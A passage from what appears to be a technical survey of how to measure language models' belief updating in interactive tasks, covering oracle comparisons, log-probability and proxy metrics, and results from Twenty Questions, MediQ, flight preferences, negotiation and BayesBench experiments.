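One step in the proof of the self-locking theory assumes that a model's future rises in belief can't add up to more than the oracle could still gain from the model's questions. Swinging beliefs can violate this assumption. For example, an updater that alternates between 0.6 and 0.5 violates it whenever the questions are useless, even in a task without noise.

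Random error in the readout inflates the sum of rises in the same way. Suppose a model's belief never changes, but each reading of it has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The error then adds an average of 0.028 per turn to the sum, or 0.28 over ten turns, so the model appears to learn. Akke and colleagues found that this kind of noise also makes a rational agent appear to over-react.

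The movement test described earlier can catch such swings. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, the economics paper behind it, points out that a Bayesian will rarely keep making large shifts while staying uncertain. In this game, the updater that uses only the latest chip has a squared movement of 2.88, but its uncertainty falls by only 0.32. For the oracle, the two figures are 0.21 and 0.24. A Bayesian's two figures are equal only on average, so a single game proves little, but the latest-chip updater's ninefold difference is suspicious.

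The sum of falls has the opposite problem, since it penalizes correct updates. When the blue chip arrives, the oracle's truth probability drops by 0.145, while the invented model's does not change. The model therefore has no harmful drift at that turn and looks better than the oracle, even though it failed to update.

It would be fairer to call a fall harmful only if it exceeds what the evidence justifies. Suppose the invented model had dropped from 0.65 to 0.30 after the blue chip. Applying Bayes' rule to its previous belief would have given 0.443, so 0.207 of the 0.35 fall was correct and only 0.143 was an error. By the same comparison, the model that stays at 0.65 is also wrong, by 0.207.

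### Using the same evidence for both accounts

The ratio of absorbed progress to information supplied may not be the share of the evidence that the model used. For the invented model, the ratio is 0.16/0.345, or 0.46. In the bag game, it at least compares beliefs based on the same chips. When an agent chooses its own questions, Zou and colleagues' definitions don't guarantee that the beliefs being compared are based on the same evidence.

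Their oracle follows the same policy as the model, but each applies it to its own belief, so they can ask different questions once their beliefs differ. Take the version of the game in which each chip has a meaningless number on its back, and suppose the policy is to look at colours until one bag reaches a probability of 0.70, and then at numbers. The first chip is red, which brings the oracle to 0.70 and raises its truth probability by 0.20. It then looks only at numbers and learns nothing more. The invented model never reaches 0.70, so it looks at all four colours and gains 0.16. Its share is therefore 0.16/0.20 = 0.80, even though it made less than half of the 0.345 gain that the colours it saw justified.

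Using a passive oracle fixes this, because it sees the same evidence as the model. Filbry and colleagues also run an *active oracle*, the one that picks its own experiments, and report the difference between its truth probability and the model's. Adding and subtracting the passive oracle's truth probability splits that difference into two parts:

$$p_{\text{active}} - p_{\text{model}} = (p_{\text{active}} - p_{\text{passive}}) + (p_{\text{passive}} - p_{\text{model}})$$

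The first bracket is the loss from the model's evidence gathering, and the second is the loss from its belief tracking. For example, suppose an active oracle looks at four colours and ends at 0.845, while a model looks at one red chip and three numbers and ends at 0.62. The passive oracle ends at 0.70. Poor choices of evidence account for 0.145 of the total gap of 0.225, and poor updating accounts for the other 0.08.

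These figures need to be averages over many runs. The active oracle and the model see independently generated results, so in any single run one may have been luckier. The gains also need to be averaged before dividing one by another. In 26% of four-chip games with bag A, red and blue tie, so the oracle ends where it began and calculating the share would require dividing by zero. In another 8%, blue is ahead and the oracle's gain is negative.

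### Probability, log probability or log odds

The share of the evidence a model absorbs depends on the scale used to measure it, even when the evidence is identical. The table compares the net gains of the oracle and the invented model after all four chips.

| Scale | Oracle's gain | Model's gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.345 | 0.160 | 0.46 |
| Log probability | 0.525 | 0.278 | 0.53 |
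| Log odds | 1.695 | 0.663 | 0.39 |

Log probability gives the highest share because it measures only the true hypothesis, whose probability rises from 0.66 to 0.845 in the part of the update that the model missed. Log odds also include the rival hypothesis, whose probability falls proportionally much more, from 0.34 to 0.155.

The choice of scale matters more when there are many hypotheses. Suppose a game starts with 1,024 equally likely words, and each question rules out exactly half of those remaining. The first answer raises the probability of the true word from 1/1,024 to 1/512, a gain of about 0.001. The tenth and last raises it from 0.5 to 1. On the probability scale, the last question accounts for about half of the total gain, although it rules out the same fraction of the remaining words as the first. On the log probability scale, every question adds ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. Log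 odds also give the early questions almost equal gains, but they become infinite once the true word is certain.

This is one reason to use logarithms in the game of twenty questions. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, read the probability that a model gives to the secret word after each answer and define the gain as

$$\Delta_t = \ln b_t(s^*) - \ln b_{t-1}(s^*).$$

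To check that this measures the use of evidence, the researchers gave Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters conversations in which a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had asked the questions, so the Qwen models' own questions could not affect the result. On average, the probability that the Qwen models assigned to the secret word kept rising, and it rose more in games that DeepSeek won.

*Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* measures the same quantity in the same game and reports that recent Qwen3 models struggle to update, even after controlling for question quality. Both findings can be true, because a rise in the probability assigned to the truth shows only that a model is updating in the right direction. Determining whether it updates far enough requires a reference posterior.

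When Auzina and colleagues use $\Delta_t$ as a reward in training, they replace negative values with zero, because large negative values had made training unstable. The reward then has the same weakness as absorbed belief progress, and it is worse on the log scale. In the four-chip game, the updater that looks only at the latest chip would receive a reward of 2.79 nats, compared with 0.71 for the oracle. A model that starts at 0.50 and ends certain of the truth has a net gain of only 0.69 nats.

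Without the clipping, log probability has an important advantage over probability because no updater with the same information as the oracle can average a larger gain than the oracle does. The updater from the first section answers 0.99 for whichever bag is ahead and 0.5 for a tie. Over all four-chip games, its average gain in truth probability is 124% of the oracle's, so it seems to absorb more evidence than exists. Its average gain in log probability is only 45% of the oracle's.

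Francetich and Kreps proved that a Bayesian's log probability for the truth, like the probability itself, does not fall on average. The log scale also leads directly to *expected information gain*, a standard measure of how useful an experiment will be. Filbry and colleagues write it as

$$\text{EIG}(\xi) = E_{y}\big[\,\mathrm{H}[p(\theta)] - \mathrm{H}[p(\theta \mid \xi, y)]\,\big],$$

where $\xi$ is the experiment, $y$ its result, $\theta$ the hypothesis and $\mathrm{H}$ the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Looking at one chip's colour reduces the entropy from 0.693 nats to an average of 0.611, so it is worth 0.082 nats. The oracle's log truth probability also rises by 0.082 on average. The expected information gain is therefore the information supplied by one experiment, measured in log probability and averaged over the possible truths. It can be computed before the result is known.

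Log odds are still the best scale for measuring the size of individual updates, but log probability is safer for measuring the share of evidence a model absorbs over many runs.

### Proxies for preferences and diagnoses

Zou and colleagues introduce the oracle only for their theory. In their experiments, they use simpler proxies for belief tracking. They ask the model for numerical scores after each answer, without assuming that these scores equal its belief.

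In the preference task, the model maintains a list of numbers $w_t$, each between 0 and 1, that estimates how much the user cares about each attribute of a film. The true list is $w^*$. The proxy is the change in *cosine similarity*, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction:

$$\text{sim}(w_{t+1}, w^*) - \text{sim}(w_t, w^*), \qquad \text{sim}(w, w^*) = \frac{\sum_k w_k w^*_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (w^*_k)^2}}$$

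Every estimate starts at 0.5. Suppose there are only two attributes, and the user's true weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The starting guess has a similarity of 0.78 to the true weights. A revised guess of 0.7 and 0.3 raises this to 0.96, so the proxy, the increase in similarity, is 0.18. A guess of 0.45 and 0.05, half the true weights, would have a similarity of 1 because similarity depends only on the ratio of the weights. The proxy also doesn't measure uncertainty, so it doesn't rise when a model becomes surer of a correct estimate.

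The medical task, MediQ, has four possible diagnoses, each with its own score from 0 to 1. If $w_t(s)$ is the score of diagnosis $s$, the proxy is the change in the correct diagnosis's lead over its strongest rival:

$$m_t = w_t(s^*) - \max_{s \neq s^*} w_t(s), \qquad \text{proxy} = m_{t+1} - m_t$$

All four scores start at 0.5 and can move independently, so they are not probabilities. If an answer raises the correct diagnosis to 0.7 and the strongest rival to 0.6, the lead grows from 0 to 0.1. If an answer instead rules out two of the three wrong diagnoses, a good reasoner would cut their scores to zero and leave the other two at 0.5. The probability of the correct diagnosis rises from 0.25 to 0.50, but the proxy is zero because the correct diagnosis and its remaining rival still have equal scores.

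Both proxies can be negative. Summed over a conversation, each gives the final value minus the initial one, so it estimates net change rather than the sum of rises in the formal definition. This is an improvement, because a score that rises and then falls back to where it started adds nothing to the total. But neither proxy can be divided by the corresponding measure of question quality to get a share. For MediQ, that measure is a count of new clinical facts, and there is no natural way to convert a lead of 0.1 into a number of facts.

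The scoring instructions in a prompt can also limit how much a score changes. In a third task, diagnosing faults in devices, the model must change each candidate's score by 0, +0.1 or −0.1 after each answer. A decisive answer and a faint hint can therefore produce the same update, and a score needs five answers to go from 0.5 to 1. For this task, Zou and colleagues record only whether the model raises its score for the true fault after an informative answer.

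They also used GPT-5 to grade belief tracking against written criteria. The table shows both scores for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 after ordinary training on final outcomes.

| Task | Proxy | GPT-5 grade |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences, three attributes per question | −0.005 | 0.238 |
| MediQ | 0.060 | 0.355 |
| Device faults, hard version | 0.130 | 0.495 |

Both methods gave higher scores to a model trained with Zou and colleagues' remedy for self-locking, so either can rank models on the same task. The scores mean little outside their own scale, however, and a proxy of 0.060 does not mean that the model absorbed 6% of the evidence.

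### Which measures need the right answer

Absorbed progress, harmful drift and both proxies require a *label*, the correct answer to each test case. For MediQ, the label is the correct diagnosis, and for the preference task it is the user's full list of weights. Labels are available during testing or training, but not when a doctor uses a model on a new patient. Auzina and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not suit tasks with several good solutions, where a model might rightly shift its probability to an answer other than the labelled one.

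Scores with the same label can measure different things, depending on which model supplies the probability. *A²TGPO* (2026), a training method for agents that use tools, measures absorbed information by tracking how each turn changes the probability that the agent itself gives to the correct answer. *CIGPO* (2026), a method for agents that read documents, takes the change in log probability from a model that stays frozen during training. An agent that updates poorly can still score well by finding a useful passage, so the score is closer to a measure of information supplied.

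We can judge a model's update without knowing which hypothesis is true if we know how the evidence is generated. The update slope requires only the likelihoods and the model's probabilities before and after it sees the evidence. For games, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) computes the correct updates from a likelihood model of what the player observes, then correlates them with the language model's updates about hidden facts such as an opponent's strategy.

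In some tasks, a researcher can calculate the truth probability by counting the remaining candidates. Zou and colleagues note in their earlier work on belief traps, in which an agent's progress stops, that this probability is $1/N$ when $N$ equally likely candidates remain and the true one is among them. The researcher can therefore track it without knowing which candidate is true. However, this is the probability that the answers justify, and the model's own belief may differ.

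Other measures need neither a label nor likelihoods, but they don't distinguish good changes from bad ones. *GuessingGame* (2025) measures the KL divergence between successive beliefs, which a separate program maintains with the help of a language model. If we apply this measure to the oracle in the bag game, the divergence from the new belief to the old one is higher for the misleading blue chip (0.066 nats) than for the second red chip (0.057 nats).

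*InfoPO* (2026) measures how much a user's feedback changes the agent's next action, and proves that success requires a minimum amount of this influence. To pick the right one of two equally likely answers 90% of the time, an agent needs at least 0.37 nats in total. That amount doesn't guarantee success, because an agent that reliably draws the wrong conclusion from the feedback is influenced just as much.

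| Measure | Correct answer needed? | Likelihoods needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Information supplied | yes | yes |
| Absorbed progress and harmful drift | yes | no |
| Change in cosine similarity or diagnostic lead | yes | no |
| Gain in log truth probability | yes | no |
| Expected information gain | no | yes |
| Update slope | no | yes |
| Distance from the passive oracle's posterior | no | yes |
| KL divergence between successive beliefs | no | no |
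| Effect of feedback on the next action | no | no |

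## Giving the same evidence to a better updater

An agent that ends a task with the wrong belief may have asked poor questions or used the answers poorly. To find out which, researchers can save its questions and answers and give them to a better updater, such as an oracle, a hand-written rule or a stronger language model. The agent and the better updater then have the same evidence, so any difference between their beliefs comes from how they used it.

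### Passive and active oracles

Filbry and colleagues compare three runs of each task. The first is the model's own. In the second, a passive oracle updates on the model's experiments and results. In the third, an active oracle starts from the same prior but chooses its own experiments.

If $\xi_i$ is the model's $i$-th experiment, $y_i$ its result and $p_0$ the prior, the passive oracle's belief in hypothesis $h$ after $k$ experiments is

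$$p_k(h) \propto p_0(h) \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(y_i \mid h, \xi_i).$$

The formula leaves out how the model chose its experiments. This is correct as long as the model has no information about the hidden answer beyond the prior and the results so far. The model is then equally likely to choose a given experiment whichever hypothesis is true, so its choice multiplies the probability of every hypothesis by the same factor, which cancels out. If a teacher who knew the secret animal chose the questions instead, the formula would have to account for that choice, because asking whether the animal could fly might itself be a hint.

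Only the comparison with the passive oracle isolates how well a model updates its beliefs. In the bag game with meaningless numbers on the chips, a model that looked only at numbers and correctly stayed at 0.50 would match the passive oracle exactly but do far worse than the active oracle.

### Four combinations of questioner and updater

Either the model or the oracle can ask the questions, and either can do the updating. Suppose that in the bag game, the model looks at one colour and three numbers, and updates as if the bags were split 55:45, as the Michigan students did. The oracle looks at four colours and knows that the split is 70:30. The table gives the probability assigned to the correct bag, averaged over all possible draws.

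| | Model updates | Oracle updates |
|---|---|---|
| Model asks | 0.520 | 0.580 (passive oracle) |
| Oracle asks | 0.577 | 0.724 (active oracle) |

Four comparisons change one thing at a time.

| Comparison | Difference | What a large difference means |
|---|---|---|
| Model asks; model or oracle updates | 0.060 | The model wastes evidence that it gathered |
| Oracle asks; model or oracle updates | 0.147 | The model wastes good evidence |
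| Oracle updates; model or oracle asks | 0.144 | The model's questions bring in too little |
| Model updates; model or oracle asks | 0.057 | Better questions alone would help the model |

Replacing only the questions or only the updater gains about 0.06, but replacing both gains 0.204. This is because the original updater barely responds to the answers, even when the questions are good, and the original questions give a better updater almost nothing to update on.

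The split of the total therefore depends on the order of the replacements. Going through the passive oracle, as in the previous section, attributes 0.144 to the questions and 0.060 to updating. Going through the other corner, where the model updates on the oracle's evidence, attributes 0.057 to the questions and 0.147 to updating. Both calculations are correct, but the larger weakness is the questions in the first and updating in the second. Filbry and colleagues' three runs don't include that other corner, so they don't measure how well a model would update on better evidence. A model that stays close to the passive oracle may be a good updater, or it may have gathered so little evidence that any updater would have reached nearly the same beliefs.

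### Replacing the updates of Qwen 2.5

Zou and colleagues ran a replacement experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model from 2024, on their preference task and on MediQ, the task with simulated patients. They kept the agent's actions the same and changed what processed the answers. One condition used the agent's own updates, and the others used stronger updaters, such as hand-written rules and frontier reasoning models. They then measured how strongly question quality correlated with the final reward.

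In the preference task, a question counted as informative if neither item was better on every attribute. Suppose one film scores 0.9 for story and 0.2 for visuals, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8. A user who prefers the first must care at least 1.2 times as much about story as about visuals. If all weights from 0 to 1 are equally likely at first, that answer rules out 58% of the possible combinations. A simple program can track such constraints. For MediQ, the measure of quality was again the number of new clinical facts.

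Better questions were only weakly correlated with reward when the agent did its own updating, but the correlation was substantially higher in both tasks when the stronger updaters did it. The agent's good questions had produced useful information, much of which the agent failed to turn into correct answers. Zou and colleagues say that weak updating "masks" the value of informative actions, which also makes it hard for reinforcement learning to reward them.

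This is good evidence that belief tracking was a bottleneck. The questions were identical across conditions, so any change in the correlation must have come from the rewards. But the correlation doesn't measure how many more cases the agent would have solved with better updates. An updater could also raise the success rate without raising the correlation, for instance by guessing the diagnosis from the patient's first description alone.

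Zou and colleagues also kept the same updater but removed the evidence, replacing every answer from the MediQ patient with "Unknown". The score of the model without reinforcement learning fell from 41.25% to 30.5%. Random guessing among the four diagnoses would give 25%. The patient's answers had raised this model's score by about 11 percentage points, so it did not ignore them altogether.

### Are good questions enough?

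*Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents*, the 2025 study of Twenty Questions, found that Qwen3 models still struggled to update after the researchers controlled for question quality, so poor questions were not their only problem. Fine-tuned models did learn to make coherent updates, which the study confirmed with counterfactual experiments. Since a fine-tuned model starts with the same general knowledge as the original, this suggests that the original models had trouble at least partly with using the answers. A lack of facts about the secret words would explain the difference less well.

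Auzina and colleagues tested the effect of better questions in the same game. At every turn, they sampled eight questions from a Qwen3 model and kept the one that most increased the model's probability for the secret word. This raised the success rate of all three models they tried (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters).

The two results are compatible. Auzina and colleagues' method selects questions that the model responds to, whether or not they are the most informative. Suppose the answer to one question would justify doubling the probability of the secret word, but the model ignores that answer. The answer to another question would justify raising the probability by only a fifth, and the model raises it by that much. The method keeps the second question, so it works around the model's weak updating. The method also requires knowing the secret word, so it can test what better questions could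 achieve, but a player couldn't use it in a real game.

### What else the replacement changes

A stronger language model usually both knows more and updates better than a weaker one. In an example from Zou and colleagues, a patient reports taking isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug with well-known side effects, for six months. An updater that has never learned about those side effects can't use the answer, however well it handles probabilities. When a frontier model does better on the same MediQ conversation, some of its advantage may be medical knowledge. This is less of a problem in the preference task because the agent already has every item's attributes.

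One solution is to build the oracle from the model's own knowledge. Filbry and colleagues do this for Twenty Questions, where no one can list the correct likelihoods for every animal and every possible question. They ask the model how well each animal fits each answer, then combine its judgements by Bayes' rule. Because the oracle uses the model's own judgements about animals, any difference between them comes from how they combine the answers. But the oracle also shares the model's factual mistakes. If the secret animal is a penguin and the model is certain that penguins can fly, both will rule out penguins once the answers show that the animal can't fly, and the gap between them will be zero.

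A hand-written rule contains less outside knowledge, but it has its own assumptions. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) uses a rule to score the questions that models ask about a hidden target. For each candidate target, an examiner labels the correct answer to the question "yes", "no" or "pass". The rule multiplies the candidate's probability by 0.98 if its label matches the answer the model received, by 0.50 if its label is "pass", and by 0.02 otherwise. With four equally likely candidates, two labelled "yes" and two "no", an answer of "yes" gives the first two 0.49 each and the others 0.01 each, after the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

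Because no candidate's probability drops to zero, the true candidate can regain probability after a wrong label. But after a "yes" or "no" answer, the rule gives the correct posterior only if the examiner errs 2% of the time and answers at random for candidates labelled "pass". If the examiner errs more often, the rule updates too strongly. The rule also needs a fixed list of candidates. *GuessingGame* avoids such a list by using a second language model to score how relevant each concept is to an answer, but its updates then depend on that model's scores and no longer provide an independent standard.

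Some systems replace the model's updates permanently. BED-LLM, a framework for gathering information with language models, fixes large parts of the probabilistic model outside the language model. Filbry and colleagues found that modern reasoning models performed comparably when they did the full update themselves, and suggest that such restrictions may no longer be necessary. That conclusion is sensible for this framework, but it does not mean that the models updated perfectly, because BED-LLM is not a perfect updater itself.

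### Giving the model the correct posterior

The experiments so far keep the model's evidence and replace its beliefs with those of another updater. Researchers can also give the model better beliefs and test whether its decisions improve. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with TERMS-Bench, a test in which a language model negotiates a single price as a buyer or a seller.

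The other side of the negotiation is a simulated trader with three hidden traits: its reservation price (the least a seller will accept or the most a buyer will pay), its urgency, and its stance, which can be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. A program decides what the trader offers and when it accepts or walks away, and GPT-5.2 only puts these decisions into words. Since the researchers know the program, they can compute a posterior over the trader's traits after every round. They can also work backwards from the last round to find the oracle, which is the best strategy for a negotiator that holds this posterior and knows how the trader behaves.

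Each of 13 language models played 1,800 negotiations. The negotiations covered six kinds of trader, including some whose messages reveal their stance, some whose messages are uninformative, and some who are openly hostile. In a third of the negotiations, no price could satisfy both sides.

To explain a model's shortfall, Zhang and colleagues compare four conditions. The base model infers the traits from prices and messages. A second version also receives a summary of the posterior each round, including the expected reservation price, a 90% interval for it and the probability of each stance. A third is told the true traits. The fourth condition is the oracle. If $U$ is the average gain from a negotiation, the shortfall splits into three terms:

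$$U_{\text{oracle}} - U_{\text{base}} = \underbrace{(U_{\text{posterior}} - U_{\text{base}})}_{\text{inference}} + \underbrace{(U_{\text{traits}} - U_{\text{posterior}})}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{(U_{\text{oracle}} - U_{\text{traits}})}_{\text{control}}$$

The inference term is the gain from replacing the model's own inference with the correct posterior. The uncertainty term is the further gain from learning the truth. The control term is meant to capture the model's failure to act well even when it has full information. The table gives each term as a share of the model's total shortfall.

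| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | about 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

Using the correct posterior closed less than a fifth of the gap for every model in the table. The gaps differ greatly in size. In the main test, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained 73% of the oracle's surplus, compared with 22% for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

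### How a share can be negative

Claude Opus 4.7 has a negative control term because it beat the oracle when given the trader's traits. Zhang and colleagues note that the oracle's strategy is only approximately optimal because it uses a limited grid of prices and traits. The oracle is also at a disadvantage in this comparison, because it has only the posterior over the traits, while the model has their true values.

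Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and can make one offer. The seller's minimum is equally likely to be 40 or 50. The oracle offers 50, which the seller always accepts, and gains 30. Offering 40 would gain 40 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 20. A cautious model offers 55 and gains 25, and still offers 55 when it receives the correct posterior. When told the seller's minimum, the model offers that amount and gains an average of 35.

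The model's shortfall is 5. The inference term is 0, the uncertainty term is 10 (200% of the shortfall), and the control term is −5 (−100%). The model's actual mistake was to offer 55 when its information supported 50. It would be wrong to blame uncertainty because its term is the largest, since the oracle faced the same uncertainty and gained 30.

It is fairer to compare the oracle with the model that has the posterior, which means adding the last two terms. Their sum is 99% of the shortfall for Claude Opus 4.7, 82% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and 106% for GPT-4o-mini. Zhang and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 as limited by uncertainty, but these numbers better fit their additional description that stronger models have trouble making decisions under uncertainty.

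The oracle has information that the model lacks about how the trader responds to offers, which explains part of the remaining gap. In a separate test with the trader's messages hidden, the researchers gave GPT-5 the equations behind the trader's behaviour, the kind of trader it faced, and the trader's urgency and stance. GPT-5's share of the available surplus rose from 0.558 to 0.636. This gain was only about 19% of the gain when the researchers also revealed the reservation price. GPT-4o-mini did worse as it received more information.

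GPT-4o-mini's inference term is negative, meaning that it did slightly worse when given the correct posterior. Zhang and colleagues suggest that extra information in a prompt can disturb how a model chooses its offers. Correcting a belief can also worsen results if the wrong belief happened to cancel out another error. Suppose the cautious buyer always offers 5 more than the highest minimum it considers possible. If it wrongly believes that the seller's minimum is at most 45, it offers 50, which is the best offer. With the correct posterior, it offers 55 and gains 5 less.

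### Why a small inference term does not mean good updating

If giving a model the correct posterior barely helps, it is probably not because the model had already worked it out. For every frontier model, the average error in its reported beliefs stayed flat or grew over ten rounds, with stance the largest source of error. Accurate beliefs also did not guarantee good results. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69% of the available surplus with an average belief error of 0.222 (0 is perfect), while GPT-4o-mini captured only 19% with an error of 0.251. Grok 4.20 had the lowest error, 0.212, and captured 60%.

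Zhang and colleagues give another reason for caution, which is that some of the simulated traders respond mainly to the agent's recent offers, so knowing their traits more precisely is less useful. A model could then have a poor posterior and still negotiate almost as well. The inference term measures how much updating errors worsen the result of a particular negotiation, and finding out how large the errors are still requires comparing the two posteriors.

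The posterior that the models received was also better than any they could have computed, because the program that calculated it used the exact rules of the trader's behaviour and the labels behind its messages, such as "pressure" or "concede", while the models saw only the messages. This advantage should make the inference term larger, so it can't explain the small gains. The likelier explanation is that the models are poor at turning a better posterior into better offers.

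A test by Zhang and colleagues supports this. It used pairs of traders that follow the same economic rules but differ in whether their messages reveal their stance. All 13 models captured less surplus when the messages were informative. The differences ranged from 0.009 to 0.063, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for nine models. A negotiator with the oracle's strategy could ignore the messages, so on average the extra evidence could not make it worse off.

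## Where belief updating stalls or overshoots

The negotiators in TERMS-Bench received new evidence every round, yet the error in their reported beliefs stayed flat or grew. Other experiments show in more detail when a model stops responding to evidence and when it responds too strongly. These experiments mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, and the newest model came out in March 2026.

### A plateau after one round

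In the flight-booking task of Qiu and colleagues, simulated users differ in their preferences about four features: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, a user prefers high or low values, strongly or weakly, or has no preference. These five options per feature give 625 combinations, and the study's 624 users are presumably all of these except the one with no preference on any feature. The table shows how often each assistant picked the user's favourite from a new set of three flights.

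| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Oracle | 58% | 81% |

Random guessing would give 33%. Qiu and colleagues describe the models as often reaching a plateau after one round, but the smallest models learned almost nothing even from the first choice, which alone took the oracle to 58%. Llama 3 70B didn't really plateau, gaining 13 points over the five rounds, compared with 23 for the oracle.

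The human participants played the assistant for 48 of the 624 users. Their improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.002) and larger than most models', but they too ended far below the oracle. The oracle checks every choice against all 624 sets of preferences, which a person can't do in their head.

Qiu and colleagues found that prompting the models to reason step by step made no meaningful difference. Describing the flights purely in numbers didn't help much either, so trouble reading the descriptions is unlikely to be the cause. Base models did no better, so training to follow instructions is also unlikely to be the cause.

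The most informative failure came from extending the task to 30 rounds, which showed that the models were not just slow learners. A model that used only one choice in six would have as much information after 30 rounds as the oracle has after five, so its accuracy should have climbed well above the plateau where these models stayed.

The experiment can't show whether the models failed to infer the user's preferences or inferred them but failed to apply them to new flights, because a wrong recommendation looks the same either way. Small size alone can't explain the plateau, since further training removed much of it in three of the small models. All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

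### Near the middle or at the extremes

Samanta and colleagues published BayesBench in mid-2026 but tested seven older open-weight models: Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. In the coin task, each model saw 100 flips of a coin whose chance of heads was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The prompt included the running totals of heads and tails, so the models didn't have to count.

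As the flips accumulated, the predictions for the three coins moved apart, more clearly in the larger models. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger models' predictions often moved too far towards 0 or 1. Average error does not show which of these mistakes a model made. For example, after 75 heads in 100 flips, the reference posterior gives heads a probability of 0.745, so predictions of 0.55 and 0.94 have the same error.

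Because the prompt asked for a prediction of the next flip, the larger models may have been better at naming the more likely side rather than holding extreme beliefs. The fair coin could help separate these explanations. If heads leads by 52 to 48, a model that always makes its best guess puts nearly all its probability on heads, while one that exaggerates the bias stays near 0.5. Averaging over many runs would hide this difference, because tails leads in about half of them.

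Samanta and colleagues connect the overshooting to earlier findings that the later stages of training make models overconfident. They tested only models that had gone through those stages, so their experiment can't confirm the connection.

A similar pattern appeared in medical triage, where the models sorted 100 cases into four levels of urgency: emergency, urgent, observation and routine. When the simulated patients described their symptoms accurately, the models recognised nearly all the emergencies. But they classed between 54% and 95% of the urgent cases as emergencies. Small models tended to move observation cases up to urgent, and larger ones moved them down to routine.

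Caution could explain why a model treats an urgent case as an emergency, but not why it treats an observation case as routine. However, nobody knows the exact likelihood of a patient's message, so this task has no reference posterior. The errors could come from over-updating, but also from poor medical judgement or disagreement with the dataset's labels. The poker and biochemistry studies provide stronger evidence of overshooting because they compared changes in belief with a standard for how large those changes should be.

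### Good inference, poor predictions

In BayesBench's movie task, each model saw 50 ratings by one user and had to infer which of four types of viewer the user was and predict the user's rating of another film. Anonymous labels replaced the titles and genres, so the models couldn't rely on what they knew about films. The table gives the average total variation distance from the reference for both the inference and the prediction.

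| Model | Type of viewer | Rating of the new film |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.614 | 0.281 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.613 | 0.367 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.558 | 0.498 |
| Llama 8B | 0.619 | 0.397 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.514 | 0.565 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.473 | 0.657 |
| Llama 70B | 0.454 | 0.530 |

The models that were closer to the reference when inferring the type of viewer were mostly further from it when predicting the rating. Across the seven models, the correlation between the two distances is −0.87. Samanta and colleagues conclude that better inference of a hidden variable does not reliably lead to better predictions.

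Part of this reversal may come from the measure. Suppose the reference gives one to five stars probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. A model that spreads its probability evenly is at a distance of 0.25 from the reference, while a model that puts all its probability on four stars, the most likely rating, is at 0.65. The second model scores much worse, but its average rating is closer to the correct 3.65. A large model that puts all its probability on its best guess would therefore do badly in the last column even if its guesses were good.

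The reference also had an unfair advantage in predicting the rating. It had access to each type's rating of the new film, which the prompt left out of the profiles so that the models couldn't look up the answer. Even a model that identified the type perfectly would still have had to estimate that type's rating of an unfamiliar film. Results were similar when the prompt kept the real titles, so missing information about the film may not be the whole explanation.

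Another test avoids both problems. It checks whether models do better when the prompt states the type they consider most likely. Some did, but the gains were small and uneven. In the triage task, the strongest models gave a probability of about 0.80 to the patient's correct communication style, such as playing down symptoms, yet their error in judging urgency stayed about the same from turn to turn. Stating the inferred style in the prompt reduced this error for several models, which suggests that they had not been fully using their inferences.

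*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* reports a similar gap between beliefs and actions. In simple games with two possible moves, a probe estimated the opponent's strategy from the model's activations. Playing the best response to that estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, this response would have captured 96.2% of the possible improvement. The model played poorly partly because it strongly preferred whichever move was labeled "A".

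The more recent GPT-5.4 mini mostly acted on its stated beliefs in games with two moves. Best responses to those beliefs would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of these games, but in 28.1% of games with three moves. A poor move is therefore weak evidence that a model, even a fairly recent one, failed to update its beliefs.

### The effect of conversation

To find out why small models gave different estimates in fresh prompts than in conversation, Samanta and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 3B, which showed the largest difference. They varied the number of coin flips in each message and measured the average error in the model's estimate of the probability of heads.

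| Flips per message | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.264 | 0.182 | 0.158 | 0.153 | 0.177 | 0.215 | 0.182 |

The error was largest when each message contained one flip, but putting all 100 flips in a single message was not the best format either. The model had access to the totals in every version, so forgetting old flips can't fully explain the error. Samanta and colleagues attribute the effect to putting very short items in separate turns. They didn't find it when each message contained a complete piece of a story.

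Taking part in the conversation had a different effect. In the social judgment task, models read 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. In one version, a model received the facts in order and gave only neutral acknowledgements. In the other, it advised a simulated poster, who told it the same facts over several turns.

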